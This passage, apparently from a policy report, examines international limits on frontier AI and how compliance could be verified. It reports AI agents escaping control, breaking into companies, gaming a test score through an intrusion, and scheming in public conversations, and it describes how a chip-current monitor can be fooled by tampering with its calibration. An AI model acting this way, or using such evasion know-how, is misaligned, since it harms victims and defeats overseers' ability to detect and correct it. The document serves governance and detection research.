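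Amodei rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so he thinks spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

By November, Amodei wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

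One critic of the plan, Karpf (2026), agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public, and the leader gains most if every company keeps its current position. Amodei's turn to legislation partly answers this objection, though a law can also protect a leader. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, and that the company draws others into a race to superintelligence while trying to set an example.

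China's objection may matter more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants to keep restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which saw an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in this reading, but it isn't unreasonable, because Amodei is in effect asking China to slow down while it is behind and to accept measures that keep it behind.

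### How much time one side can gain

His insistence on chip restrictions follows from some simple arithmetic. Suppose a rival is *g* months behind and continues at full speed, while the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed. The rival catches up after *g* / (1 − *s*) months. With a lead of six months, the result is:

| Leader's speed | Months until the rival catches up | Progress the leader has given up |
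|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 6 months' worth |
| Half | 12 | 6 months' worth |
| Three-quarters | 24 | 6 months' worth |

However gradually the leader slows down, it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead before a competitor overtakes it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates the American lead at about seven months.

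Amodei wants an extra year or two. American companies could not provide that by themselves unless China also slowed or chip restrictions widened the American lead. This estimate is a little too pessimistic, because it assumes that the pace of Chinese companies does not depend on that of American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models, and American agencies accuse some of them of copying those models, so a slowdown by American companies would probably slow Chinese companies too.

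### A draft treaty with limits on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They have drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

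The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Every country would be invited to join the agreement. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the two powers alone would fail in a couple of years, when the next most advanced country caught up. Members would therefore use trade controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects.

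The main limits apply to training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum under these limits. People could keep using existing models but could not train a new one on that scale.

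The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate, someone with 16 of them could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP unnoticed in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

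A limit on computing does not by itself stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, which is twice the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce. This is the most intrusive part of the plan, since governments would have to decide which mathematics and software their citizens may work on.

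Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and societies spend heavily to prevent much smaller risks. Their argument is strong if that estimate is right, but the estimate is a collection of opinions about something that has never happened, so a government could reasonably give it less weight. They also admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest reaching the treaty in stages.

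The treaty is a poor remedy for break-ins like those of 2026. It would prevent the development of much more capable agents, but people could keep using models that can already break into companies, so members would still need containment standards.

### When the limits would end

A government might be more willing to accept limits if it knew how they would end. Finke looked at the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and climate, and found none that list conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. The terms mostly set out how a single dissatisfied member can leave.

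He assumes a limit on training like MIRI's, with NATO members and China as parties, and judges possible exit conditions by four standards. In his order of importance, a condition should:

- reflect whether the danger has really fallen
- leave governments enough control over their own decisions
- be easy to verify
- have worked in earlier treaties

No simple condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it isn't tied to the level of danger, and companies could spend the wait preparing to race again. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with it about whether unemployment matters as much as a rogue AI, or about how much risk to accept.

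Finke recommends limits that last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up on the first day, would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, given how little anyone knows now about what proof of safety would look like. But many governments will dislike signing before they know the conditions. Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, which may be the only thing that makes the agreement acceptable.

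He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. He reasons that a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the data centre was ready. But a short notice period also helps a member that wants to cheat, since it could give notice when its own data centre was nearly finished. Longer notice would be safer if members could already see one another's chips.

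### What the governments want

Trump has been the clearest opponent of international limits. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. But his administration has ordered Anthropic to restrict two models and delayed one from OpenAI. It seems to object mainly to other countries having a say. In Congress, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

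In May Bessent said there would probably be no talks with China about AI if China were ahead. In November he said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. He sees no conflict between racing China and talking to it, because he thinks the American lead is what makes China willing to talk.

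Xi sounds more open to limits. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He did not say what China would give up to do this. His government also objects to American chip controls, and would probably want any negotiation about pace to cover them.

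States without frontier developers suffer from break-ins and depend on foreign models, so they need both safety and access. Under MIRI's draft, they would have no seat on the council at first. Some are looking for other suppliers. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Such countries may well suspect that a slowdown designed in Washington would leave them with older models and no vote. To win their support, an agreement would have to promise them continued access to existing models and repairs.

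### Where the disagreement lies

One dispute is whether slowing down helps rivals. The arithmetic above suggests that it does if the leader acts alone. But Bessent himself says China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If that gap limits Chinese models too, the United States can slow down more than his argument implies without losing its lead. If Chinese companies can instead stay six months behind with worse chips, he is right to worry about the lead, but chip controls are achieving less than he hopes.

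People also disagree about whether better AI helps defenders more than attackers. Bessent's case for a lead depends on defenders gaining at least as much as attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski find the evidence mixed. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March that a full attempt at a simulated company attack cost about £65, so attackers can try very often. The centre also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. The immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If so, more repair staff would help more than a better model. A lead also does not protect a country from its own agents, and every publicly described break-in by escaped agents in 2026 involved American models.

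The deepest disagreement is about how near and how great the danger is. Axios compared the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both slowed down. The comparison also fits countries, but only if the danger is small. In the invented example below, the numbers are one country's gains, and *R* is its expected loss from a disaster that racing might cause. For simplicity, *R* is the same whether one country races or both do.

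| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | −*R* |
| Race | 4 − *R* | 1 − *R* |

If *R* is zero, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If *R* is 2, a country gets 3 if both slow down and only 2 if it races alone, so it should slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival races, the country should race too, because it gets −1 by racing and −2 by slowing down alone. Believing in the danger is therefore not enough to end a race, and neither are good inspections if one side thinks *R* is below 1.

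Trump talks as if *R* were close to zero, while Scher and colleagues write as if it were very large. Amodei seems to think it is rising quickly, perhaps to a dangerous level during 2027. Joint tests could do more than any treaty text to reduce this disagreement, because two governments seeing the same results would find it harder to differ so widely.

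## How compliance could be checked

A government that has promised to report AI break-ins will sometimes have good reason not to. Reporting one means admitting that one of the country's own companies failed, and it may also reveal how capable the company's models are and lead to claims for compensation. The government can avoid all of this by staying silent, unless somebody finds out.

### When silence stops paying

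Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 10 points in embarrassment, claims and lost secrecy if it makes a report. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it loses the same 10 points and another 20 because other governments stop trusting it. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the government loses an average of 30*p* points by keeping quiet, so it loses less by reporting only if *p* is above one-third.

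Other governments could change this calculation without improving detection. Heavier penalties might raise the loss from being caught to 60. Protection for governments that report, such as a cap on compensation or a promise not to ban the product, might halve the loss from reporting to 5.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence if *p* is 10% | If *p* is 20% | If *p* is 40% | Reporting is cheaper if *p* is above |
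|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| Heavier penalties | 10 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 17% |
| Protection | 5 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 17% |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 8% |

If the chance of discovery is 20%, the government reports when either change is made, but keeps quiet when neither is. At 10%, it reports only if both are made. Protection is probably the more practical change, since few countries could impose a heavy penalty on the United States or China.

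The more break-ins a government conceals, the greater its risk of being caught. If each has an independent 10% chance of being discovered, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will be, and other governments would then start looking for the rest. But the officials who decide whether to conceal them may expect to have left office before any are discovered.

The example also assumes that the government knows about the break-in. In 2026 developers often knew about break-ins long before any government did, so other states would need evidence from inside companies as well as evidence about governments.

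### Victims, staff and evaluators

Victims could provide evidence, but many of them noticed nothing in 2026. Their security teams could look for signs that an intruder is an AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, draws on interviews with 14 specialists about this and related questions. Those who discussed agents' behaviour thought an agent might do far more than its task required, or use the skills of a state's hackers on a trivial target. It might also use stolen passwords that had never appeared for sale online.

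These were educated guesses made before the July break-ins became public. The Hugging Face case fits the second sign fairly well, since hundreds of agents carried out a sophisticated intrusion to improve a test score. However, a victim could not tell from any of these signs whose agent it was.

Employees may know about a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as relatively simple to set up but of uncertain effectiveness. Much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person has an independent 2% chance of speaking up, there is about a 10% chance that somebody will when five people know, and a 64% chance when 50 do. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret training project, which needs a large staff, than a brief escape, which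 a few engineers on night duty could deal with.

An engineer who wrote directly to a foreign government might also break a contract or a secrecy law. An agreement could require each country to let staff report to a domestic office, which would have to tell the affected government about any break-in abroad. This would work less well if the state itself wanted to hide the incident, so Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

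Evaluators placed inside a company could compare its incident reports with its logs. METR's six employees at Anthropic are the closest existing example. Six people cannot read the records of every test, so evaluators would need to choose for themselves which runs to search. Their access would also have to cover contractors, because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during Irregular's tests.

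China has little reason to trust an American organisation that the company invited, and American companies would not welcome Chinese officials. Evaluators from countries that both governments accept might be a workable compromise. Each government could reject individual evaluators, as governments can with IAEA inspectors. The evaluators could report only whether the company had disclosed every break-in they found in its logs, without passing on the logs.

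### Large computing sites

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it easier to detect than a computer break-in. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Cooling equipment is the main sign, and the method may fail for smaller data centres.

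Satellites cannot reliably identify a site with only 10,000 chips. This is a serious weakness for a treaty like MIRI's, whose main limit would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, such a site could exceed that limit in about 28 hours.

Records of chip sales help, but they have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less computing, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

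Once inspectors know about a site, they have to find out what its chips are doing. Most of the technical methods are at an early stage:

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Researchers already use them | Reliable detection of smaller sites |
| Sensors that measure a chip's electric current | Laboratory tests | Trials across a whole data centre |
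| Security features inside chips | Some are already common | Designs that rival governments would trust |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Mostly designs | Suitable devices and a way to interpret the data |
| Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster | A proposed method | Use in an agreement between governments |

Work on the current sensors has progressed most visibly. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether methods for identifying a chip's work could withstand deliberate evasion. By November, researchers had run several such tests.

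In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor first recorded the chip while it was idle and while it did permitted work, such as answering prompts. A monitor then flagged anything that looked different from these recordings. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

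This approach needs no examples of forbidden work. According to Kimpson, two other studies from 2026 used such examples, and their classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests. Detection fell to as low as 43% against some unfamiliar disguises, though in one of the studies an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

But Kimpson's monitor is easy to sabotage while inspectors are setting it up. About 90 seconds of training, slipped into roughly half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm level, made it miss one form of hidden training completely. The sabotaged monitor still caught undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so a simple check would not have exposed the problem. The results are encouraging, but they come from a small model on one chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

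A sensor that detects training would probably not catch a hacking agent, because an agent uses a chip in much the same way whether it is breaking into a company or answering a customer. Traffic fingerprints might be more useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that passes between a data centre's AI computers and the outside world. Investigators would still need a reason to ask for a developer's logs, but once they had them, they could perhaps use the fingerprints to check that nothing was missing.

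### What outsiders can find in public

Public information needs no inspector's permission. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled AI system might leave, and recommend starting with three methods:

- collecting conversations with AI systems that users have published
- searching internet records for unexpected connections or copies of an agent, and watching traffic to the companies that run frontier models
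- comparing what an agent tells its operators with what it actually does

Bollinger and colleagues are most confident about watching traffic, because an agent that relies on a frontier model usually has to contact one of a few providers. Watching traffic would have done little to expose OpenAI's agents, which ran on the company's own infrastructure. Ordinary customers also send so many requests that high volume alone is weak evidence of an escaped agent. They say that none of the three methods depends on AI companies' cooperation, but they rate detecting unexpected connections and copies as having low feasibility without a regulator's access to data.

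Their most ambitious proposal is an international monitoring body that would collect such evidence and warn governments, but would not regulate companies or handle emergencies. It would combine work by governments, universities and independent researchers, and AI security institutes would help it obtain confidential data. They suggest a budget of about $50 million for the first two to three years, mainly from charitable foundations and with no money from AI companies. They acknowledge that the body would have no power to demand records, and that most foundations interested in AI safety are American or British.

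The body would be most useful if it could question governments, like the central office suggested earlier for unexplained intrusions. It could then ask about specific public evidence, such as the agents' posts in the German wiki case, which outside researchers made public before OpenAI did.

The Loss of Control Observatory already collects published conversations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered about 3.4 million posts from X that contained screenshots of conversations or links to them. An AI model discarded nearly 95%, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these out of 9 for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that users or developers do not share) or related behaviour.

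Excluding duplicates and experiments, the study found 698 incidents with a score of at least 5 between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. More talk about scheming therefore cannot easily explain the whole increase. More people using agents might explain some of it, but the study did not measure use.

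The evidence for individual incidents is often weak. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score, which allows for partial evidence or a fairly minor problem, and none scored 9. Screenshots can also be fake. The scoring seems reasonable, since on a sample of 52 posts Claude agreed with the human reviewers' joint verdict slightly more closely than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

The count has kept rising. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. In one case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so its user could have the place. The Observatory calls such cases loss of control, a much broader use of the term than the International AI Safety Report's.

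The Observatory can count only incidents that somebody notices and posts about on X, and most of the people who post are software developers. It could alert governments if a widely used model suddenly misbehaved in many places, but it is much less likely to reveal what an unreleased model did during a company's own test. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents themselves.

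### Promises that governments can and cannot check

How easily other states could check a promise depends on the traces that a violation leaves. The last column below is the author's judgement.

| Promise | Main evidence | Can other states check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff a contact point and confirm receipt | The reply to a test message | Yes |
| Build no very large secret data centre | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Mostly |
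| Run no prohibited training at a declared site | Inspectors, staff, sensors | Only with inspectors on site |
| Isolate hacking tests | Visits and test logs | Only with permission to visit |
| Report break-ins abroad | Victims' and developers' logs | Sometimes |
| Report brief escapes that reached no outside system | Developers' logs | Rarely |
| Refrain from secret hacking with AI | Intelligence work and attackers' mistakes | Rarely |

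A brief escape onto a developer's own network may leave no trace outside that network, and the developer can delete its logs. Evaluators might find the escape, but only if they were already inside the company and happened to search the right run.

Secret hacking is even harder to check. One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable model needs at least 8 to 16 chips to run, and some designs need 72 or more. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A military unit could therefore run a hacking model in an ordinary server room, on far too few chips for these methods to work. Even if the victim noticed the attack, it might not be able to tell the agent from a skilled human team.

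Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This seems right for break-ins, but the sensor tests suggest that detection of hidden training is improving.

### The risk to secrets

Companies and governments may object that inspectors could steal sensitive information. The objection is strongest against taps that intercept data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues propose letting both sides examine these devices, restricting what the devices can send out, and exempting small-scale computing. They also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

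Other forms of inspection reveal much less. A sensor that measures electric current does not read a model's code or weights, and evaluators can answer an agreed question without taking documents away. Military laboratories would probably refuse even these inspections. An agreement could exempt them, as the nuclear notification convention exempts weapons, but other governments would then have no assurance about the users most likely to hack in secret.

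### Promises without inspection

The history of confidence-building measures, which are modest promises meant to make states' behaviour more predictable, suggests that an agreement can be useful even without inspections. In Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, though none of them had a right to inspect.

In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large military exercise without saying how many troops were involved. The omission broke a specific promise, so other governments could point to it. In 1986 the states that had made this promise agreed to give notice of smaller exercises too and to allow one another to inspect on site. They were building on an existing rule and several years of practice with unverified notices.

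Notices about AI incidents could work in a similar way. In the payoff example, a formal promise increases the penalty for being caught because the government has also broken its word. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the heavier penalty may be enough to change the government's decision. At 2%, the average penalty for silence would still be only 1.2 points, so the promise would achieve very little by itself.

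The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly trust can fail when violations are hard to detect. It banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. A government can safely accept an unverified promise to send warnings, since it is no worse off if none arrives, but it would be reckless to stop training its own models because a rival had made an unverified promise to do the same.
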